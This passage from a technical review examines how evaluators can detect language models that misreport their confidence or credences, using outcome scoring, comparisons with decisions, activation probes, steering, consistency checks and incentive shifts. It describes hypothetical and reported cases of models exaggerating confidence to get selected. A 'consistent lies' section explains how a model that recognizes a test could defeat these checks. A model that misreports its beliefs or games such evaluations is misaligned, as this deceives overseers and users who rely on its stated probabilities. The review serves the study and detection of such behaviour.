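| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
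|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model did better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. The articles helped even models that had no part in the training, which is good evidence that training improved the search. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both had the same articles, so most of the improvement came from how the model used the articles.

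Training may have taught the model to weigh evidence better, or to report probabilities closer to what it already believed. The trained model had an advantage of about 0.035 even without articles, so part of the change did not come from reading evidence. That part could also be a change in either the model's credences or its reports.

### What an evaluator can learn from outcomes

Outcomes can still reveal some effects of misreporting. If a model's credences are calibrated and it distorts them by a fixed one-to-one rule, as Model B does, the distortion increases the reliability term. Resolution stays the same because each credence still has its own report. But sincere overconfidence, as in Model A, has the same effect.

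Forecasts that are too cautious are equally ambiguous. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, reports that language models tend to hedge toward 0.5 and identifies training on human ratings as the likely cause. The system uses Platt scaling, a formula that can move probabilities away from 0.5. One version changes 0.7 to 0.81. This correction works equally well whether the model believed 0.7 or believed 0.81 and wrote 0.7, so its success does not show whether the caution was in the model's belief or only in its report.

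The caution is not universal. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied this version of the formula to the average forecasts of a group of models, which worsened their Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

A model can also misreport by giving the same report for different credences. Suppose a model has correct credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 for three groups of events but reports 0.6 for both of the higher groups. Of the 60 events in those two groups, 60% occur, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though it misreports its credence for every one of them. Merging the two groups lowers its resolution to 0.0384, as before, and raises its Brier score from 0.202 to 0.208.

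Someone who has only the reports and outcomes cannot tell that a resolution of 0.0444 was possible. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, under the Brier score, the loss equals the average variance of the best probabilities among cases with the same report. They suggest using a strong reference model to estimate those probabilities. Those estimates could show that the reports left out information in the evidence, but not that the forecasting model had detected it.

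Low resolution may mean that the model cannot tell the cases apart, but it may also come from a habit of using round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

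When Dai and Wang changed the confidence scale to 0–20, every model's ratings distinguished better between its right and wrong answers, relative to its ability at the task. Some of the information loss therefore seems to depend on the format of the question, which deception would not easily explain.

Comparing a model's stated confidence with another signal can reveal a loss that calibration does not show. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) made this comparison for small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*.

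| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but only half the resolution of agreement among answers. After calibration, it mostly stayed near the base rate of 28%. The model's answers therefore carried information that its stated confidence did not, but this does not necessarily mean the model was concealing it. When a model states its confidence, it may have no access to how much its answers would vary over ten attempts. Stated confidence also depended heavily on the wording of the request. Confidence given as a number from 0 to 100 had a correlation of only 0.13 with confidence given as a choice among five verbal labels.

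Occasional misreports are the hardest to find. Suppose a model correctly believes that each event has a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7, and reports its beliefs honestly except on ten questions, where it has something to gain and reports 0.7 instead of 0.5. Events forecast at 0.7 then occur 65% of the time. Reliability rises from 0 to 0.001 and resolution falls by 0.003. Chance alone adds about 0.006 to the reliability of 100 forecasts like these, so the evaluator probably wouldn't notice the misreports.

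An evaluator who suspected the right ten questions could check them separately, given enough similar cases, and find that events the model forecast at 0.7 happened only half the time. This would look suspicious if the questions were all about the developer's products, but the model might sincerely overrate those products because its training data praised them.

### A second measurement

An evaluator needs evidence about the model's credence beyond the report being tested to tell Model B from Model A. One source is the model's decisions, which Yamin and colleagues compare with its stated probabilities. Another is its internal activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* uses a probe to extract a separate probability from them. The evaluator can also ask for the same forecast under different incentives, which should not change an honest report if the evidence stays the same.

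## Comparing reports with the model's decisions

A credence should affect what an agent does as well as what it reports, so the agent's decisions can serve as a second measurement of it. Suppose Models A and B both report 0.9 for the same 30 events, and we tell each to accept a bet only if the event has a probability of at least 0.8. Model A's credence is 0.9, so it accepts, while Model B's is 0.7, so it declines. Model B's decision shows that it exaggerated its credence, which no amount of data on reports and outcomes could reveal.

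Researchers ask for the report and the decision in separate conversations, because a model that has just written "90%" might choose the matching action only to be consistent with its own text. This separation is an advantage over experiments on people, who remember what they said.

The comparison works only if the model acts on the goal it is given. A model that reports 0.9 and declines the bet may have a credence below 0.9, or it may not have applied the threshold. Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that avoid this problem by making no assumption about the model's goal.

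### Whether the action adds information

Suppose a model reports a 0.6 probability of heart disease for each of 60 patients, and 36 of them have it. The reports look perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses the disease in 30 of these patients, of whom 21 (70%) have it. Of the other 30, only 15 (50%) do. The diagnoses partly separate the sick from the healthy, so the model must have used information that it left out of its reported probabilities.

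The first test looks for this pattern. If the report is the model's credence, then among cases with the same report, the action should carry no further information about the outcome:

P(action | report, outcome) = P(action | report)

We can run the test without knowing the model's goals. One doctor may diagnose a disease at a probability of 0.2 because missing it would be terrible, while another waits for 0.8. But neither has a reason to treat two patients differently if that doctor thinks both are equally likely to have the disease. Their choices may vary at random, but that variation would be unrelated to which patients are ill. The proof also covers agents who dislike risk or give too much weight to small probabilities.

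The test still assumes that the value of an action depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. A model that preferred to diagnose older patients for some unrelated reason would fail the test if age predicts the disease. Yamin and colleagues accept this because they see no observable difference between such a preference and a belief about who is ill.

### Whether choices follow the report

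A model that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the first test, since its actions carry no information. The second test therefore requires the model's choices to change consistently with its reports. Suppose a model can only diagnose the disease or rule it out. If it diagnoses the disease in 10% of patients when its report is near 0.2, 60% when it is near 0.5 and 20% when it is near 0.8, no fixed weighting of missed diagnoses against false ones can explain its choices.

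The study also let models defer, which makes the test more complicated. Here is a reasonable pattern:

| Report near | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 25% | 70% |

Deferral becomes more common and then less common, so the test can't require the frequency of every action to move in one direction. Instead, it gives each action a number from 0 to 1 for how much more attractive the action becomes when the disease is present. With 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing, the average across the model's choices rises from 0.05 to 0.40 to 0.825. A program searches for numbers that make the average rise at every step, and the model fails only if every set of numbers makes the average fall at some step.

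A drawback of assuming nothing about goals is that the test also passes a model that diagnoses the disease less often as its reported probability of the disease rises. Such a model's decisions resemble those of an agent whose goal is to make wrong diagnoses.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests together are as strong as possible in this setting. If a model passes both, its record matches that of some roughly rational agent who believes the reports.

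### Four medical tasks

The researchers applied the tests to heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic in crying infants. They used 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. They tested four model settings, which gives 16 pairs of model and task.

All 16 pairs failed the first test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict the disease from the report alone and another to predict it from the report and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the mean squared error, averaged over the four tasks.

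| Model | Reduction in error from adding the action | Tasks with strictly monotone choices | Standard deviation of repeated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.10 |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs, including all four for heart disease. This prediction comparison is probably more reliable than a test that treats the five repetitions of a case as independent, because it never uses the same case for both training and testing. The repetitions share one outcome, so treating them as independent can create a false link between action and outcome.

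On the second test, nine of the 16 pairs were strictly monotone. Another six were consistent with choices that sometimes stayed the same but never moved the wrong way. The remaining pair, Llama on the fever task, violated monotonicity by a small margin.

All 16 pairs still failed the first test after the researchers recalibrated the reports. This is expected, because recalibration can't add information that the reports lack.

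### Rounding and noise

An honest model could fail the first test just by rounding. Suppose it diagnoses a disease whenever its credence is above 0.35, and rounds its reports to the nearest multiple of 0.05. If its credences for two patients are 0.33 and 0.37, it reports 0.35 for both but diagnoses only the second. The action therefore adds information to the report, and with enough data the test will detect it.

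Rounding to multiples of 0.05 has a tiny effect, though, because it moves a report by at most 0.025. If the credences are calibrated, recovering them exactly would lower the mean squared error by at most 0.025², or about 0.0006. That is 0.3% of a typical error of 0.2, far below the 5% found for the strongest models. Coarser rounding can matter more. If a model's reports are always 0.2 apart, rounding can move them by 0.1, which raises the limit to 5% of that error.

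Random variation is a more serious explanation. When the researchers repeated a question, the reports had a standard deviation of about 0.10. A decision from another conversation can therefore provide information about the model's usual estimate that a single noisy report lacks. By the same arithmetic, this could reduce the error by up to 5%, although one decision would achieve only part of that reduction. Noise could explain much of the average result for the strongest models, but not the heart disease results. On that task, repeated reports from GPT-5 with high reasoning had a standard deviation of only 0.06, so noise could account for a reduction of at most about 2%, but the decision reduced the error by 9.9%.

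Whether the noise counts as misreporting depends on what we take the credence to belong to. If it belongs to a single conversation, the report and the decision could honestly express different credences. Smolin and Wilder found some support for this view. They could usually predict a model's decision better from a report that followed the same stretch of reasoning as the decision than from a report that followed a different one.

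### One belief behind sixteen answers

In their main experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. One question asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating or a range, and 13 asked for a decision. The experiment did not take any particular report as its starting point.

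They then assumed that the model's belief in each case is a single hidden number, that its stated probabilities scatter around this number, and that its chance of choosing each action rises with it. After fitting these relationships on some cases, the researchers used the answers to the three probability questions in new cases to infer the belief and predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred the belief from the decisions and used it to predict the stated probabilities.

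The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not improve the predictions, although it should have if the models had used one estimate for reporting and an unrelated one for acting.

The researchers also found that, for the best models, the numerical probability alone recovered more than 90% of the predictive power above chance that all the other answers provided together. This is good evidence that capable models act as if they hold beliefs, and that their reports carry most of the information in those beliefs.

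The comparison is weaker evidence that the numbers are honest. If a model exaggerated every probability by the same rule, its reports would still rank the cases correctly, and the method couldn't detect the exaggeration because it uses the reports themselves to set the scale of the hidden belief. Yamin and colleagues' tests can't detect it either. Model B gives a different report for each credence, so its reports contain all the information behind its actions, and they rise with its credences. If Model B diagnoses whenever its credence is above 0.6, an observer who trusts its reports will merely conclude that its threshold is higher than 0.6.

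### Decisions with stated costs

To detect a fixed exaggeration, the evaluator must specify when the model should act. Some of Smolin and Wilder's questions did this in three equivalent ways. They told the model to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 33.3%, to decide whether to accept a bet that won two points or lost one, or to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. If a model reports 0.45 when it believes the probability is 0.33, but otherwise follows instructions, it will start screening patients only when its reports reach 0.45.

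Of the three models shown in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched its decisions closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Exaggerated reports would have shifted all three thresholds alike, so these differences more likely come from how the models handled the instructions.

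Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also set the correct probability by generating the data themselves. This let them divide the extra expected loss from a bad decision into a part due to the report and a part due to an action that doesn't fit the report. Suppose the correct probability of disease is 0.3, the loss from a missed case is 4 and the loss from a needless treatment is 1. The expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from treating and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from not treating. If the model reports 0.1, the action that fits its report is not to treat, so the first part is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. If it treats anyway, the second part is −0.5 and the total is zero. A negative second part suggests that the model acted on a better probability than it reported.

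A mismatch between report and action can also mean the model is bad at applying the costs. Sun and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-5.5 the probability and asking only for the action. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose correctly, so its mismatches in separate conversations probably came from acting on a different probability from the one it reported. With no reasoning, it chose correctly only 87% to 90% of the time. In a training experiment, rewarding decisions alone improved the decisions without a matching improvement in the reported probabilities. Training can therefore create a mismatch between reports and actions even when nothing rewards the model for hiding its beliefs.

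Some models' decisions barely respond to the stated penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or 91%, confident. On very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 51%, but across penalties of 10 or more its choices agreed with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Like the other nine models, it nearly always answered.

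Wang and colleagues mention that a model's true confidence may fit its decision to answer better than its reported confidence does. But at the highest penalty of 100, the models would then have to be 99% confident on questions they mostly got wrong. It seems more likely that they have a habit of always answering, which would reveal little about their credences.

Other experiments show that confidence influences whether a model answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from its token probabilities, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. They also altered internal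 activations associated with confidence in another model, Gemma 3 27B, and its abstention rate changed from 66.5% to 7.0%.

A report can match a model's behaviour and still be a poor guide to the facts. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on factual questions. The model's stated confidence was higher for a question it answered than for one it declined in about 94% of pairs, but higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in only 52%. Such reports may well be honest under the behavioural definition of credence, even though they are not accurate.

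Actions can also change while reports barely change. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), adding fabricated evidence made models commit to an action 48 percentage points more often, while their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. Yamin and colleagues' first test could miss this gap because it looks for actions that provide information about the outcome, which actions based on fabricated evidence do not.

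### Probabilities that should fit together

Evaluators can also compare a model's reports with each other, which requires neither decisions nor outcomes. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one report must be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such errors by the profit a bettor could guarantee. If the bettor sells the model a ticket on each party for 60 cents, and each ticket pays $1 if its party wins, the bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

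They used ten checks of this kind, all of which can be run before any question resolves. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of the second rule correlated at 0.92 with the forecasters' Brier scores. The check on opposites was less reliable, correlating at 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

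Averaging over cases gives a more demanding check. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked models whether a textile plant would close, given reports from several sources of uncertain reliability. The correct probability that one newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 probability of closing if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be

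0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the average implied by its other answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the typical gap was less than 2 percentage points. Potash also reworded some questions to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro still had substantial contradictions after the rewording. Within each model, the answers with the largest gaps had two to five times the error of consistent answers. Part of this link is automatic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

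The averaging check can detect some exaggerations that the check on opposites misses. Suppose a model squares the odds of every credence before reporting it. A credence of 0.7 becomes 0.84 and a credence of 0.3 becomes 0.16, so reports on opposites still add up to 1. If two kinds of patient are equally common and the model's credences for them are 0.9 and 0.5, it reports 0.99 and 0.5, which average 0.74. But its credence for a patient of unknown kind is 0.7, which it reports as 0.84.

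A contradiction like this doesn't prove a misreport, because the credences themselves may be inconsistent, as people's often are. In Yamin and colleagues' study, models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on an averaging check. The measured inconsistency also depends on how the credences are obtained. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 when they were read from its token probabilities, and by 0.122 when the model stated them.

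A forecaster can easily be consistent without being honest or knowledgeable. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the consistency checks. When they adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or pass other checks more often.

### Consistent lies

Yamin and colleagues concede that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deceive their tests. Suppose a model believes that a drug has a 0.3 probability of causing harm, but reports 0.1 and makes every recommendation as if the probability were 0.1. Its actions will agree with its report under any stated threshold. If it also adjusts its related probabilities to be consistent with 0.1, the consistency checks will not detect the deception. Outcomes could eventually show that 0.1 was too low, but not whether the model was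 deceptive or sincerely mistaken.

If a model cares whether patients come to harm, acting on a false probability normally means making recommendations that it expects to be worse. But no patient is at risk in a hypothetical case, so a model that recognizes the test can report a false probability and make decisions that match it without harming anyone. Decisions from ordinary use, where the model expects real consequences, would therefore be better evidence of its credence, although the evaluator has less control over what else influences them.

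## Comparing reports with the model's internal states

A model that makes its decisions agree with a false report may still compute a different estimate while producing its answer. Researchers may be able to find that estimate in the model's activations with a probe. If the probe outputs 0.7 when the model reports 0.9, the difference may indicate a misreport, depending on what the probe learned to detect.

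### How to train a probe

Researchers have the model answer thousands of questions and save its activations at one layer, for example just before it gives each answer. They label each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. A simple probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the activations were only two numbers, 1 and 0.3. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, z is 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, and the probability is 0.77.

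Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower its logarithmic penalty on the labels, and leaves the model unchanged. The researchers then compare the probe's readings with the model's stated probabilities on new questions. Besides ECE, they usually compute the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them could ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC.

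Because the logarithmic score is proper, this training moves the probe's readings toward the fraction of answers with similar activations that are correct. It doesn't use any measure of the model's credence.

### Probing a forecasting model

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues probed Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast. It typically reads five news articles, reasons about a question such as where a court hearing will take place, and gives an answer with a probability that it is right. The prompt includes an instruction to maximize a reward based on the Brier score.

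The test set had 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions. The model's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above it. Answers with a stated probability of 0.75 were right only 44% of the time, and those at 0.93 were right 70% of the time. The probe's readings were close to the observed frequencies over the whole range. The researchers also trained probes for two general-purpose models.

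| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Part of the first probe's advantage may come from selection, because Sarfati and colleagues tried three designs at 36 layers and seven points in the text and seem to have chosen among them using results on the test questions. One design ranked answers well but was persistently overconfident, so training on outcomes does not guarantee calibration.

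The probe's remaining ECE of 0.044 could be mostly due to chance. With ten bins holding equal numbers of forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.02 if all 3,020 forecasts were independent, and about 0.06 if the ten forecasts for each question always succeeded or failed together. The probe was also better calibrated than the stated probabilities on questions from two other news sources, but by a smaller margin (0.064 against 0.089, and 0.140 against 0.178).

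The GLM probes also ranked answers better than the models did. Some of the reasoning texts already contained a draft answer or probability, which could distort this comparison. When the researchers excluded those texts, the probe's AUROC was 0.110 higher than the model's for GLM-4.5-Air, but only 0.055 higher for GLM-4.7-Flash, which was not a statistically significant difference.

### Removing and adding evidence

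The same study tested whether the model's written reasoning reveals which articles influenced its forecast. The study removed one article at a time, in 1,303 comparisons, and measured how much the stated probability and the reasoning changed. The two changes correlated at only 0.22. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt.

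They also added a fabricated article to each of 489 questions. The model usually followed the false article and cited it. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions.

Changes in a probe's reading correlated at 0.57 with changes in the forecast and went in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the direction matched in 79%. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a lie detector.

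The two correlations are not directly comparable, because the 0.57 includes the fabricated articles and the 0.22 does not. The measure of change in the reasoning is also crude, because it counts overlapping words and characters. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" would barely affect it.

A bigger problem is that the probe tracked changes in the *stated* probability, so it can't show whether the forecast itself is honest. At most, it detects reasoning that leaves out an article's influence. If a model lowered its report to please someone while its credence stayed the same, a good measure of credence would stay the same too.

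### Steering stated confidence

Miao and Ungar found that the cosine of the angle between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence was below 0.04 at every layer, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Readings along perpendicular directions can still be correlated if the activations tend to vary along both at once, so the researchers also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. These sets were about as far apart as randomly chosen ones.

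They then changed the activations, a technique called *steering*, and measured the effect on stated confidence. They asked the same questions under 11 instructions that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations when the model stated less than 25% confidence from the average when it stated more than 75%. Adding or subtracting a multiple of the resulting direction moved Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to as high as 99% or as low as 23%. A direction found on mathematics problems moved Llama's confidence on trivia questions between 6% and 77%, but Qwen's only between 53% and 64%.

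Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate how likely the model was to solve each problem, and steered its stated confidence toward that estimate. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

Steering shows that this direction affects what the model states, but not that the model believed the probe's estimate, since the researchers could equally have steered it to state 20% for every problem. The comparison also favours the steered reports, because the researchers calibrated the probe's estimates on known results but did not adjust the original stated confidence.

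### Learning calibration from the labels

A probe trained on outcomes can be better calibrated than the model's reports even if the model is completely honest. The building-projects model reports its credence of 0.9, but the probe learns to output 0.7, the share of projects that finish on time. The 0.7 came from the labels, so it doesn't show that the model knows the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.9.

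Such a probe also cannot distinguish Model A, which is honest but overconfident, from Model B, which has correct credences but exaggerates them in its reports. The probe would output 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 for both models, although only Model B's activations encode those credences. For either model, the probe's ECE would be zero, compared with 0.10 for the model's reports, and the probe would rank the forecasts in the same order as the reports do.

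The results for Eternis-Forecaster fit this pattern: its probe was much better calibrated than the stated probabilities but had almost the same AUROC. The probe may have done little more than recalibrate the stated probabilities. Similar AUROCs do not prove this, since two signals can rank answers equally well overall and still be right about different cases. A more direct test would be whether the probe and the stated probability together predict outcomes better than the recalibrated stated probability alone.

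When a probe ranks answers much better than the reports do, the activations must contain information that the reports lack. In an extreme example from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 98% of its answers to trivia questions. Its reports had an AUROC of 0.55, while probes reached 0.62 to 0.84. Recalibration that preserves the order of the reports could not close that gap. But the extra information need not be part of a credence. A probe might learn that answers about obscure people are often wrong, and combine that cue with others in a way the model never does.

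### Recalibrating the stated confidence

A fair comparison would recalibrate the stated confidence using the same kind of labels that trained the probe. One way is Platt scaling, which replaces a stated confidence c with

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b

and chooses a and b to fit the outcomes. For example, a = 0.73 and b = −1.04 turn 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44, which are the frequencies observed for Eternis-Forecaster. They also turn 0.5 into 0.26, however, and that model's lower probabilities needed little correction, so isotonic regression would suit it better. Platt scaling preserves the order of the reports whenever a is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

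Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated stated probabilities in a test on competition mathematics, but not in their forecasting tests. The model in the mathematics test had already been trained to state calibrated confidence. After isotonic regression, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities.

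*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) applied Platt scaling to both kinds of signal for Qwen3.5-9B. The last row of the table is labelled "direct mean", which appears to be the model's average stated confidence.

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
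| Nonlinear probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |

Scaling moved the stated confidence from the worst ECE of the three to the best. The linear probe kept the best Brier score, but its lead over the stated confidence shrank from 0.037 to 0.014. More than half of the probe's original lead therefore came from calibration that the stated confidence could also gain by using the labels. The remaining lead probably reflects better information about which answers were right.

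Other results are harder to attribute to the labels. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, 2026) trained a probe only on questions from TriviaQA, which Qwen3-14B answered correctly 73% of the time. They then applied it to a different set of factual questions, on which the model was right only 27% of the time. On the new questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.529 and 0.812 for the model's stated confidence. A probe that had only learned the success rate on TriviaQA would have been far too confident on these questions.

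Xi and colleagues also argue that recalibrated reports transfer poorly to new kinds of question. Shi and colleagues found a similar weakness in three commercial models. Scaling fitted to a mixture of datasets lowered the ECE of the models' confidence signals to between 0.04 and 0.09 on the mixture, but the ECE within individual datasets remained between 0.14 and 0.18.

Probes do not always transfer well either. On mathematics problems, the probe trained on TriviaQA still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical questions ranked statements well but had an average ECE of 0.341, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.135.

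The probe in Xi and colleagues' study mainly detected which questions the model could answer. It was less able to tell correct from incorrect answers to the same question, with an AUROC of only about 0.65. The researchers also trained a model to state the probe's readings as its own confidence, which lowered its ECE on unfamiliar datasets from 0.542 to 0.113. Training it to state how often it got each question right worked less well, even though those frequencies were better estimates of its accuracy. The researchers suggest that the probe's readings were easier to learn because the model already encoded the information behind them. This result supports the idea that the model represents what the probe detected, but it does not show that the original model used that information.

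### When an internal state counts as a credence

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, each a matter of degree. One of them, *accuracy*, requires the state to match the truth on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. They measure the accuracy of credences with a strictly proper score.

A probe can be accurate without tracking truth, because other properties, such as being widely accepted or easy to verify online, can coincide with truth in a test set. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that correctly classified more than 80% of statements about common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

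*Coherence* requires the readings to pass consistency checks like those for reports, and two statements with the same meaning should get the same reading. *Uniformity* requires one method of reading the state to work across subjects. The mathematics and medical results cast doubt on whether this holds.

The accuracy standard is poorly suited to future events, because we cannot assume that the model has true beliefs about them. A probe trained on forecast outcomes learns what happened, whether or not the model could have believed it. We could instead train the probe on settled facts and then apply it to forecasts. This would keep the forecast outcomes out of its training, but it relies heavily on uniformity.

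The remaining standard, *use*, requires the model to rely on the state when it works out what to write. Researchers can test this by changing the state. For example, if a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, they can alter the activations that seem to encode whether umbrellas keep people dry. If the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that information. Sarfati and colleagues only read the forecasting model's activations, so their results do not show that the model used the information in them.

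### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The best causal evidence that a model uses its internal confidence comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who steered Gemma 3 27B's confidence and changed how often it declined to answer. They built the steering direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, all answered correctly, so it did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Steering toward confidence made the model answer more questions without adding to its knowledge, and its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

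However, the effect is partly built into the method. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the token probability of the best answer and that of the option to abstain. Their steering direction therefore points partly from abstaining toward answering, whatever the model's confidence. They also estimate that 67% of the effect worked through shifts in confidence, but their measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining, which is close to the behaviour that confidence is meant to explain.

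Another of their results avoids this problem. Before offering the option to abstain, they asked each of four models how likely its answer was to be right. This stated confidence helped predict which questions the model later declined, even after they accounted for its token-based confidence. Honest reports should help predict what a model will do, and these did, even though they were worse than token-based confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

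In Gemma, the activations just before the answer contained information about both kinds of confidence and a little about whether the answer was correct. Once the researchers accounted for the two confidence measures, the remaining information about correctness did not predict abstention (AUROC 0.51).

A probe trained on outcomes may pick up information that the model never acts on. A better way to look for misreports would be to train a probe to predict the model's decisions when the stakes are stated, then compare its readings with the model's reports. This probe could not become calibrated by learning from the outcomes. The training decisions would have to come from situations where the model had no reason to fake them, or the probe would learn the false probability behind the faked decisions.

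## Changing the incentives and watching the reports

An honest report depends on the evidence and not on what the forecaster gains from the report. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same question twice with the same evidence, changing only the benefit of a high or low answer. If the model's credence stays the same but its reports differ, at least one of them is a misreport.

Suppose Models A and B have credences of 0.9 and 0.7, but both report 0.9 when a high report will win them a job. When the report has no effect on who gets the job, Model A still reports 0.9, but Model B reports 0.7. This drop reveals Model B's exaggeration without any outcome data. Zhou and colleagues used this design and found that agents raised their stated confidence to get selected.

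A shift in a model's reports when the incentives change doesn't show which report was false. A model that moves from 0.7 to 0.9 may believe 0.8 and misreport both times. If training has taught a model to exaggerate everything, its reports may not shift at all. A shift is therefore much stronger evidence of misreporting than the absence of a shift is of honesty.

### The MASK benchmark

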